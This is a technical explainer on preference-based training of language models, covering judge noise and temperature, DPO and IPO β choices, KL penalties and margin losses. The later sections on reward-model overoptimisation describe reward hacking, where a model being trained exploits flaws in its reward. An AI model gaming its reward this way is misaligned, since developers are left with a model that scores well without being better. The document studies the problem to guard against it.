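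Comparisons reveal the ratio between two judges' temperatures, but not either temperature itself. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove that the choice probabilities determine the rewards and every judge's coefficient 1/s up to one common factor and a constant added to all rewards. The proof requires that chains of comparisons connect all the items, and that chains of shared comparisons, on items with unequal rewards, connect all the judges. The common factor can be negative, because reversing the sign of every reward and every judge's coefficient leaves the predictions unchanged. Ruling that out requires assuming that reliable judges outnumber those who are systematically wrong.

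To compare their temperatures, experts and crowdworkers should label some of the same pairs. If experts choose the better answer 90% of the time and crowdworkers 75%, the log-odds are 2.20 and 1.10, so the crowdworkers' temperature is twice the experts'. The loss can then divide the reward gap by 1 for expert labels and by 2 for crowd labels. Estimating this ratio reliably takes many shared pairs, and the ratio may vary by subject, since crowdworkers could match experts on tone but fall far behind them on medicine.

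### What a wrong temperature costs

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of this question. It uses the rationality coefficient 1/s, so overestimating rationality means assuming an s that is too small. The experiments simulate a person in a gridworld, a board of coloured cells where the reward depends on the colours along a path. The person can demonstrate a path, choose between two paths, or stop a robot partway along one. The learner has 1,000 candidate reward functions and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule.

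The researchers estimated s in a separate calibration phase. They gave the person four known reward functions and asked for five responses to each, so s was the only unknown. The learner then used this estimate of s to infer a new reward function from five more responses. The researchers measured performance by how much true reward was lost by acting on the learner's best guess of that function. When the person was very noisy, the calibrated learner did much better than one that set s to 1, and about as well as one given the true value. Underestimating the person's rationality hurt performance less than overestimating it.

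Calibration was less reliable when the simulated people had systematic biases. It helped with short-sighted people and with people who attended only to extreme rewards, but not with those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, the calibrated learner often did much worse than one that was given the exact bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) also finds, in small simulated tasks, that assuming the wrong kind of error harms learning far more than the errors themselves do. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead takes a nearby reward instead of a distant one. A learner that models errors as random noise infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

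Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people on five reward functions, with five comparisons and five demonstrations for each. They estimated s for each reward function from the responses to the other four. Calibration improved learning from demonstrations, which they had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, because the participants rarely chose the worse path. The study therefore supports calibrating s for a difficult form of feedback. The warning against overestimating rationality in pairwise choices is based on simulations and three short propositions.

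The first proposition is that if a person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever s the learner assumes. Assuming too much noise would then be harmless with a perfect judge. But the proof compares only e raised to the chosen option's reward and omits the denominator, the sum over all the options. That works only if the sum is the same for every candidate reward function and no candidate gives the chosen option a higher reward than the true one does. Suppose the true reward puts path A ahead of path B by 1 and a false candidate puts it ahead by 3. With s at 1, a choice of A has probability 73% under the true reward and 95% under the false candidate, so the false one fits better.

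According to the second proposition, the learner grows more confident as the assumed rationality rises, but the proof covers only the two extremes. With a uniform prior and a rationality of zero, every candidate stays equally likely. As rationality grows without limit, only candidates that rank the chosen option first remain. Between these extremes, confidence may not rise steadily. If two candidates are equally likely at first, and one puts the chosen path ahead by 1 and the other by 10, their probabilities become 38% and 62% with s at 3, but a very large or very small s leaves them at 50% each.

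The third proposition holds up best. It states that after a wrong choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed rationality rises. The proof gives an upper bound on that likelihood after one mistake, and it needs only the choice formula and a fixed true reward. If the better path scores 2 higher, the probability of choosing the worse one is 27% at a temperature s of 2, 12% at 1 and 1.8% at 0.5.

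A dataset also contains correct choices, which favour a smaller s. The table averages over correct and incorrect choices for a lead of 2 and a true s of 1, with the rewards held fixed.

| Assumed s | Predicted share of correct choices | Average loss per label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.43 |
| 1 (true) | 88% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 0.95 |

The loss can't exceed 0.69 however large the assumed s, but it grows without limit as s shrinks. This is a better argument for the asymmetry than the first two propositions, and it shows that the asymmetry depends on rewards having a fixed size. In the gridworlds, the list of candidates fixes that size, but a neural reward model can rescale its rewards. If the assumed s is half the true value, the model learns rewards half as large and its predictions don't change.

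In a reward model with free scale, too large an s inflates the rewards, so the same KL coefficient lets the language model move further from its starting point. The cautious choice would therefore be a smaller s or a larger λ. Ghosal and colleagues instead recommend erring towards too little rationality, which means too large an s.

### Tests on language models

Those experiments used small tasks, a short list of candidate rewards and explicit Bayesian inference. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a test with a language model in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They used pairs of answers, one correct and one that reflected a cognitive bias, such as giving too much weight to a first impression. They simulated judges who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train a seven-billion-parameter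 language model.

The researchers tried fixed rationality coefficients of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 (s from 10 down to 1), and the results were roughly the same. On the larger dataset, the trained models answered correctly about 1.7% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Accuracy rose to 67.6% when the researchers set the coefficient separately for each comparison, using another language model's estimate of how biased the choice was.

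The scale argument implies that a fixed s would make little difference here. The reward model could absorb any constant into its rewards, and no constant makes the answer with a quarter of the votes score higher than the one with three quarters. The usual form of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, also divides rewards by their spread among answers to the same prompt, which removes most of any remaining difference in units. But these judges were systematically wrong rather than noisy, so the experiment doesn't show how much a fixed s matters when most labels are right and the training method preserves the size of the rewards.

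### Where the logistic curve comes from

The formula σ(d/s) follows if each judge's perception of each answer contains an independent error from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve used to model extreme values. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution. Kaufmann and colleagues give practical reasons for choosing the Gumbel distribution, including that it yields a simple formula whose gradient is easy to compute. It also satisfies Luce's axiom, which in choice theory means that adding a third option doesn't change the relative odds of the first two. Nobody chose it on the basis of measurements of judges.

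In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors instead. A third option, common in theoretical work, is that the probability of a correct judgment rises in a straight line with the gap, with limits at 0% and 100%. The table scales all three so that judges are right 90% of the time at a reference gap.

| Reward gap | Logistic | Normal | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
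| Half the reference | 75% | 74% | 70% |
| Reference | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Twice the reference | 98.8% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Three times the reference | 99.86% | 99.994% | 100% |

Logistic and normal errors are hard to tell apart on close pairs, but at three times the reference gap, a judge with logistic errors mislabels one pair in 730 and a judge with normal errors about one in 16,500. A single slip on a clear pair therefore distorts the fit more under Thurstone's model, which assumes normal errors. The loss on a wrong label grows with the square of the gap under that model, but only in proportion to the gap with logistic errors. A project worried about slips would do better to add a flip rate than to switch to normal errors.

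Sun and colleagues propose replacing the Bradley-Terry model with a classifier designed only for order consistency, which means that it ranks answers correctly even if its probabilities are inaccurate. The classifier learns to predict whether an answer won its comparison from that answer alone, and its log-odds serve as the score. They tested it with simulated judges whose rationality coefficients ranged from 0.5, which made 38% of labels wrong, to 10, which made 5% wrong. They trained each reward model on 40,000 labels and then used it to pick the best of 500 answers.

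The classifiers' performance fell less as label errors increased, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The simulated judges followed the logistic formula exactly, so the classifiers' advantage can't come from a flaw in that formula. It more likely reflects how the two methods learn from limited, noisy data. The experiment used the scores only to pick the best of 500 answers, which depends only on how the answers rank, so it didn't test how well classifier scores would work with a KL penalty.

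### Calibrating s with pairs of known difference

Measuring s requires pairs of answers whose difference in quality is known independently of the judges. For language models, one way to make such pairs is to plant factual errors in copies of correct answers and count each error as a loss of one unit of reward. Researchers then ask judges to choose the more accurate of two versions with different numbers of errors. A logistic regression of the judges' choices on the difference in errors, with no intercept, has a slope of 1/s.

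The planted pairs should cover a range of differences, because flipped labels distort the estimate most on clear pairs. The table shows the choices that judges with an s of 2 would make, first without flips and then with a flip rate of 0.05. It also shows the s that someone would infer from the second set of choices if they ignored the flips.

| Extra errors in the worse answer | Correct, no flips | Correct, 5% flips | s inferred if flips are ignored |
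|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 61% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 73% | 71% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 88% | 84% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 98% | 93% | 3.0 |

If the inferred s rises with the difference, judges are probably making slips as well as missing small differences, and the analyst should fit ε and s together. The rise could also mean that the eighth error matters less to judges than the first, so planted errors should be similar in importance and easy to count separately.

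If there are no flips, the most informative pairs for estimating s are those that judges label correctly about 92% of the time. A hundred labels on such pairs give a standard error of about 15% of the true 1/s, compared with about 41% for pairs that judges label correctly 62% of the time. Ghosal and colleagues used twenty comparisons for calibration, which would leave a standard error of at least a third of the true 1/s.

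Once s is known, the reward model can still train with s at 1. Multiplying its rewards by the measured s converts them into planted errors, so a length penalty or a second reward can use the same unit. The conversion holds only if the judges are as sharp in ordinary labelling as they were in the calibration. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to judge by a reward function they have been given. Judges who are looking only for factual errors may also notice more of them than usual, and their s for accuracy may not predict their s for tone. In the gridworld simulations, an s estimated with one reward function worked well with another for short-sighted people but poorly for over-optimistic ones. A project that labels several kinds of task should therefore repeat the calibration for each.

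## The KL coefficient: how far to follow the judges

A developer who knew exactly how often judges err would still have to decide how far the judges' choices should move the language model. In RLHF, the KL coefficient λ controls this directly. In DPO, λ is only one part of β, and in practice β also affects how fast the model learns.

### Where β = λ/s comes from

Written as a formula, the best possible model under the KL penalty is

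π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + λ log Z.

The last term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, which leaves

r₁ − r₂ = λΔ.

Putting λΔ into the Bradley-Terry formula σ((r₁ − r₂)/s) turns it into σ(λΔ/s), which is σ(βΔ) with β = λ/s.

Suppose a developer wants a λ of 0.1 and sets β to 0.1, assuming that s is 1. If s is really 2, then λ is βs, or 0.2, twice the intended KL penalty. If one unit of reward represents one factual error, as in a calibration with planted errors, judges with an s of 1 would prefer the answer with one fewer error 73% of the time, and DPO would multiply that answer's odds over the other by e^10, or about 22,000. Judges with an s of 2 prefer it only 62% of the time, and DPO multiplies its odds by e^5, or about 148. The developer would have needed a β of 0.05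 to get the intended result.

The preference data can't reveal this mistake. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that the DPO likelihood doesn't identify λ and s separately unless something else fixes the scale of the rewards. A developer who assumes λ = 0.1 and s = 1 will minimise the same loss on the same labels, and get the same model, as one who assumes λ = 0.2 and s = 2.

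The derivation also assumes that the language model can represent the best solution for any reward. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when it can't, DPO picks, from the rewards the model can express, those whose choice probabilities come closest to the judges'. Pairs that appear often in the data count for more in this comparison.

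Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first answer's probability always lowers the second's. If almost all comparisons are between the first and third answers, training with β at 1 raises θ to about 1. The probability of the second answer, which is the best, falls from 33% to 9%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. These judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and supply unlimited labels, so a better estimate of their reliability would not have helped. Real language models have billions of adjustable numbers, but far fewer than the number of possible answers, so β = λ/s is an approximation for them.

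### What β does to a vote

With many labels on a pair, DPO's predicted probability matches the vote share q, which means that βΔ equals log(q/(1 − q)). In terms of odds,

trained odds = reference odds × (q/(1 − q))^(1/β).

If 75% of judges choose answer 1 over answer 2, they favor it by 3 to 1. With β at 1, training multiplies the reference model's odds of writing answer 1 rather than answer 2 by 3. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by 3^10, or about 59,000. If the reference model had no preference between the two, then when the trained model writes one of them, it would write answer 2 25% of the time with β at 1 and about once in 59,000 times with β at 0.1.

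Bayes' rule gives one interpretation of the exponent. Suppose one answer is right, each judge picks it 75% of the time, and the reference odds are the odds before anyone votes. One vote for answer 1 multiplies the odds that it is right by 3, and ten independent votes multiply them by 3^10. So a β of 0.1 gives a 75/25 split the same weight as ten such judges who all agree. This moves the model towards the right answer if the dissenting quarter made mistakes, but it almost entirely removes the answer they prefer if they have different tastes.

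The effect can be large even when no answer has a clear majority. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes a population with three groups and three answers. One group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent in every other comparison. If the first group is slightly smaller than the other two, answer 1 gets the highest fitted reward, and a model that only maximises reward will always give that answer.

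A KL penalty softens this outcome, and a larger β softens it more. Suppose the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population and the reference model gives each answer equally often. With the same judges, the trained model gives answer 1 about 38% of the time when β is 0.1, 75% of the time when β is 0.01, and almost always when β is 0.001.

Small changes can produce a factor as large as 59,000, because the factor applies to a whole answer and a model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Raising the probability of each token in a 200-token answer by about 5.6% multiplies the probability of the answer by 59,000.

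### When each pair has one label

When each pair has a single label, widening the gap Δ lowers the DPO loss for any β. The slope of the loss, −βσ(−βΔ), is negative however large Δ is, so changing β affects how quickly the gap grows but doesn't limit its size.

Azar and colleagues showed this with three answers and one label for each pair. Together, the labels ranked the answers from best to worst. They trained a small table of probabilities for 18,000 steps, and DPO ended up always choosing the top answer at every KL coefficient they tried.

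They attribute the problem to the function log(q/(1 − q)). When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO in effect maximises the average of this function, minus the KL penalty. Raising a vote share from 99% to 99.9% increases the function as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, and it has no upper limit. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation or IPO, maximises the average vote share itself, which can't exceed 1. The IPO loss on one label is, up to a constant factor,

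(Δ − 1/(2β))².

IPO measures reward as a probability of winning, so it has no temperature, and β here is just the KL coefficient λ.

To find where training ends for a pair with many labels, take Δ as the gap in favour of answer 1. A share q of the labels pulls Δ towards 1/(2β), and the remaining labels pull it towards −1/(2β). The average squared error is lowest at the mean of these targets:

Δ = q/(2β) − (1 − q)/(2β) = (q − ½)/β.

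With a single label, the target is 1/(2β), or 5 when β is 0.1. The table shows how much each method multiplies the odds of answer 1 over answer 2.

| Share of labels for answer 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 75% | 59,000 | 12 | 22,000 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 | 8.9 million |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 | 330 million |
| 100% | no limit | 148 | 490 million |

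With the same β, IPO moves the policy much less than DPO does. Near an even split, log(q/(1 − q)) is about 4(q − ½), so IPO widens the gap only a quarter as much. To keep the influence of close pairs the same, a project that switches from DPO to IPO should start with a β about a quarter of its DPO value, as in the last column.

IPO limits the damage from trusting a single label, but it doesn't estimate how reliable that label is. If 80% of judges would choose answer 1, the correct IPO gap is 0.3/β. A model that memorises one vote for answer 1 reaches 0.5/β, which is two thirds too large, whereas DPO's gap would have no limit. A model that memorises a flipped label will still learn the wrong preference. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible answers, so their results confirm the mathematics but don't show that IPO trains better language models.

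### How the optimizer affects β

A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model, but it also makes the model move more slowly, because β is a factor in the slope. Before training, Δ is 0 and the slope is −β/2, so halving β halves the first update under plain gradient descent.

Kruzhilov measured the combined result by training Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 preferences with stochastic gradient descent. He used the same learning rate in every run and five random seeds for each setting. The model diverged most from the reference model at a middle value of β, whereas it would have diverged most at the smallest value if β only controlled the KL penalty. The divergence reached 0.83 per token with β at 0.002 but only 0.54 with β at 0.01, and it stayed near zero when β was very small. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%, as expected from the formula.

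His explanation is that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope falls below some tolerance c, which depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the noise in the updates. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to c gives the gap at which this happens:

Δ = log(β/c − 1)/β.

If β is below 2c, the slope is too small from the start and the model hardly moves. The gap is widest when β is about 4.6c and shrinks as β grows further. Kruzhilov estimated c at about 0.0006 from the same runs, which gives the values below.

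| β | Gap Δ at which training stops | Predicted probability of the recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.002 | 424 | 70% |
| 0.01 | 275 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 51 | 99.4% |

With one label per pair, no finite gap is optimal, so the stopping point depends entirely on the optimizer. In the last column, the model's confidence in the judges rises from 50% to 99.4%, although the labels are the same in every row.

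Most language model training uses AdamW instead, an optimizer that rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients. This hides much of the effect, although Kruzhilov found the same slowdown under AdamW when β was very small. The common default of 0.1 is also far above the peak he measured, and around that value the usual relationship seems to hold. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05 increased the margin on the first token of an answer from 3.79 to 4.07, and the number of confident hallucinations from 1,595 to 1,701 across about 22,000 queries. Both increases are in the expected direction but small for a fourfold change in β.

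Validation loss is a poor guide to choosing β because the DPO loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a small β with a large Δ can give the same loss as a large β with a small Δ. In one of Kruzhilov's comparisons, a run with β at 0.01 and another with β at 0.02 and half the learning rate had almost identical validation losses. Their divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points.

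He proposes dividing the loss by β, which leaves the optimum unchanged and stops β from scaling the gradient. Researchers can then change β without also changing the speed of learning. With plain gradient descent, dividing by β is equivalent to changing the learning rate, and he doesn't claim that it produces better models than well-tuned ordinary DPO.

This double role may explain why researchers describe β in opposite ways. *SP^2DPO* (2026) and Pollanen's *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) both associate larger values with stronger updates, and Pollanen calls β "alignment pressure". This description is reasonable for short runs with a small β, where the size of the updates matters most. In the derivation of DPO, which describes the end of training with many labels per pair, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

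Pollanen trained three seven-billion-parameter models for 200 steps at each of 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. On logic questions, Mistral-7B favoured the correct answers on average only when β was 0.008, 0.010 or 0.012. Near the edges of this range, changing the random seed could change whether it favoured them. The test used only three logic questions, so the exact range means little, but the sensitivity to the seed is a reason not to choose β from a single run.

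He also reports that training with a β of 0.02 did damage that further training at 0.01 didn't repair. However, the models in that comparison trained for twice as many steps as those that used 0.01 throughout, which could account for the difference.

The β that scores best on a benchmark may depend more on the learning rate, the number of steps and the seed than on the reliability of the judges. It is safest to read that β as λ/s when the developer has retuned the learning rate for each β and longer training hardly changes the result.

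### Whether a larger penalty makes up for noisy judges

Under the formula β = λ/s, a developer who wants to keep λ fixed should halve β if the judges turn out to be twice as noisy. Noisy judges produce vote shares closer to 50%, which already narrows the fitted gap, and raising β to make the model follow them less closely would narrow it further. Similarly, in IPO, a flip rate of 0.2 reduces every fitted gap to 60% of its proper size, so restoring the original gaps would take a β 40% smaller.

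This reasoning assumes there are enough labels for mistakes to average out. With limited data, some mistakes still affect the trained model, and a stronger penalty might reduce their effect. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* by adding controlled amounts of noise to preference labels.

They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They then produced labels with one of three kinds of noise:

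- Random noise reverses the correct label with the same probability on every pair, like a flip rate.
- Stochastic noise follows the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable temperature, so most mistakes fall on close pairs.
- Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each answer's score before comparing them, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

They varied the rate of each kind of noise from 5% to 50% and trained the smaller model with DPO. They then measured how often the large reward model scored the smaller model's new answers higher than its answers from before training.

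More noise always lowered the win rate, and the effect grew as the noise rate rose. Ten additional points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at a noise rate of 45%, but it made the model worse at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate.

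The shape of the curve fits the earlier calculation of how the number of labels needed grows with noise. Raising the noise from 10% to 20% less than doubles that number, while raising it from 40% to 45% quadruples it.

A stronger KL penalty did not make up for the noise. The researchers' standard β was 0.5, already five times the common default, and raising it generally gave no benefit. On the summarisation task, a higher β reduced the win rate under random and stochastic noise. Raising the dropout rate, the proportion of the network randomly switched off during training to prevent memorisation, significantly harmed performance.

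This is what one would expect if a larger β weakens correct and incorrect lessons alike. The win rate also favours models that move away from their starting point, because a model that stays close to it scores near 50% by construction, and the win rate doesn't reflect side effects that the large reward model can't detect. The study therefore shows only that a larger β didn't improve answers by the judges' own standard, not that it offers no protection.

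Filtering worked better. The researchers kept only pairs for which the large reward model had high confidence that one answer was better. A confidence threshold of 0.8 improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise, even though it discarded more than half the pairs, but a threshold of 0.99 left too little data. Filtering didn't help with random noise, which affects clear pairs as often as close ones. The filter used the true scores, which aren't available in a real project, so the gain there would probably be smaller.

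The noise rates in this study measure disagreement with a reference label, so applying them to people requires care. The study puts the noise in human labels at 19% to 37%, citing *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Those figures match how often judges in that work disagreed with one another, 19% of the time excluding ties and 37% including them. The rate without ties implies that only 11% to 19% of labels are wrong, which would put those judges on the flatter part of the curve.

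The ordinary DPO loss also assumes much of this noise. The table shows the temperature that produced each noise rate under stochastic noise.

| Noise rate | Temperature, summarisation | Temperature, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 1.06 |
| 40% | 3.90 | 2.45 |

The large reward model defines the unit of reward, so judges with a temperature of 1 behave exactly as its scores predict. They would disagree with the reference on roughly 21% of summarisation pairs and 29% of assistant pairs. A project with a noise rate in that range may have judges who fit the standard model well, so the rate alone is no reason to change β.

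One later experiment points the other way. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) used DPO to train a language model on its own judgments of its answers. With β at 0.1, the model solved 5.06% of problems on its first attempt. The best DPO configuration, with β at 5, solved 13.56%, although ordinary training on example answers did better. The paper suggests that the model often couldn't tell its better answers from its worse ones. If so, the labels resembled the 50% end of the noise curve, where any movement away from the reference model is harmful and a large β helps by preventing it. Collecting better labels or skipping DPO would address the cause more directly.

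### Protection against errors in the reward model

The usual argument for the KL penalty applies even when judges make no mistakes. A reward model trained on correct labels can still give some bad answers high scores, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards those answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using labels with no judging mistakes. A six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, labelled pairs of answers by always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

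As the language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score followed the formula d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and b was smaller for larger reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes win rates under DPO and similar methods, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem.

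In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty only limited d. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever λ was, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) makes a stronger case for the penalty. Runs with a KL penalty stayed stable, though only when λ was chosen carefully, while runs that instead rewarded the model for keeping its answers varied were prone to over-optimisation.

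A simple calculation shows how much reward error should raise λ. Suppose the true rewards of the reference model's answers have a normal distribution with variance v, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with variance w. Training then raises the average true reward by v/λ, whatever the size of the error, and produces a KL divergence of (v + w)/(2λ²). If λ₀ would be the right coefficient for a perfect reward model, the right one here is λ₀(1 + w/v). When w equals v, the same improvement takes twice the divergence it would with a perfect reward model, and the right coefficient is 2λ₀. If the reward model's scores have already been scaled down to allow for its errors, λ needs no further increase.

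In this model, reducing λ never lowers the true reward, so the fall in the gold score must come from errors that aren't normal and independent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. An error is light-tailed if large values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly. The paper proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, then reducing λ can raise the true reward without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some models achieve an arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no KL divergence but are no better than the reference model.

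An example with made-up numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t², so one answer in a trillion scores above a million. A model that gives such an answer once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average reward by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015, because the model rarely departs from the reference model. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of 50. In the heavy-tailed case, no practical value of λ would prevent the model from shifting toward these rare answers.

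Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. These results apply to total scores, so they suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. Their positive result also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they think is probably not true of real errors.

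Other penalties could protect better if heavy tails do occur. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises very large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6, compared with a KL divergence of 0.00015. When the researchers deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed or attacked the reward model with chosen tokens, Rényi penalties kept the learned and true rewards closer together than KL did. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related change to DPO, using the chi-squared divergence, as provably robust to over-optimisation.

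In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead penalise the size of the gradient, which steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely affect its reward. They argue that a reward model's exploitable errors tend to be narrow peaks. This penalty outperformed a KL penalty in their tests with learned reward models, rule-based mathematics rewards and language models as judges. It may not help with broad errors, however. If most judges prefer longer answers regardless of quality, the reward may rise smoothly with length, leaving no narrow peak to avoid.

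They also note that some recent training recipes omit the KL penalty when fixed rules check the answers, but that omitting it with a learned reward model or a language-model judge risks reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits flaws in the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward.

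*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that limiting KL divergence keeps reward hacking rare only if the limit is small and the reference model rarely hacks the reward. With a limit of 0.5 for a whole answer, a behaviour that the reference model shows 0.1% of the time could rise to 13%, and one that it shows 10% of the time could rise to about 50%. Divergence in actual training can be much larger. At the 0.83 per token that Kruzhilov measured, a 200-token answer would have a divergence of about 166, and a limit that high would rule out almost nothing.

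A strong penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), where training would otherwise have suppressed reward hacking, raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because the penalty pulled the model back towards its initial mix of correct and incorrect solutions. Choosing the coefficient therefore means comparing the judges' reliability with the reference model's, which requires measuring both.

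## The margin: how large a difference a choice is taken to show

A label records which answer a judge chose, but not how much better that answer seemed. A margin m supplies the missing amount by assumption. When the judge chose answer 1, the loss is:

−log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m).

The margin, m, is in units of reward. Setting it to 0 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When m is 1, a reward gap of 1 between the two answers gives a loss of 0.69, the same as a gap of 0 without a margin, so training pushes the two rewards apart more strongly.

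Some methods apply one margin to every pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists this as a common extension of the reward-model loss. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses it in a DPO-like method that needs no reference model.

Other methods use a larger margin when the judge states a stronger preference. For its 2023 Llama 2 models, Meta asked annotators to rate each choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure", and gave stronger ratings larger margins. In Lambert's example, two answers with scores of 5 and 2 would produce a margin of 3.

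In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) add graded margins to DPO. They prove that if judges perceive each answer's reward with an independent Gumbel error, σ(r₁ − r₂ − m) is the probability that answer 1 seems better by more than m. Using the loss therefore means assuming that the judge saw a difference of more than m.

### The ties that a margin implies

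If g is the reward gap r₁ − r₂, judges who behaved as the loss describes would choose answer 1 with probability σ(g − m) and answer 2 with probability σ(−g − m). When the margin m is above zero, these probabilities add up to less than 1. For two equally good answers and a margin of 1, each answer has a probability of 27%, which leaves 46% assigned to neither answer.

In a model that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967, the remainder is the probability of a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain that Rao and Kupper wanted to allow for judges who can't perceive small differences. Such a judge declares a tie unless the perceived difference exceeds a threshold m, and the win probabilities are exactly σ(g − m) and σ(−g − m).

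| Margin m | Ties between equally good answers | Ties when the reward gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 11% |
| 1 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 35% |
| 3 | 91% | 72% |

Meng and colleagues recommend margins between 0.5 and 1.5. That range covers judges who would declare a tie on from a quarter to almost two thirds of equally matched pairs.

They also mention that statisticians call a margin in a Bradley-Terry model a "home advantage", but the comparison is inexact. In a football league, the away team might win with probability σ(g − m) and the home team with the remaining probability, because the away team is fixed before the match. The margin loss subtracts m from whichever answer won, as if both teams were playing away, so the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to less than 1.

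Most preference datasets contain only forced choices, so they hold no ties and nothing in them supports a particular value of m. Someone has to choose the value, because training can't find it either. Lowering m makes every recorded choice more probable, so an optimizer free to adjust m would reduce it without limit.

A project can measure the margin m if it lets judges declare ties. Under the Rao-Kupper model, if the reward gap is g, the log-odds of choosing answer 1 are g − m and the log-odds of choosing answer 2 are −g − m, so their average is −m. Suppose 50% of judges choose answer 1, 20% choose answer 2 and 30% declare a tie. The log-odds are 0 and −1.39, so the margin and the reward gap are both 0.69.

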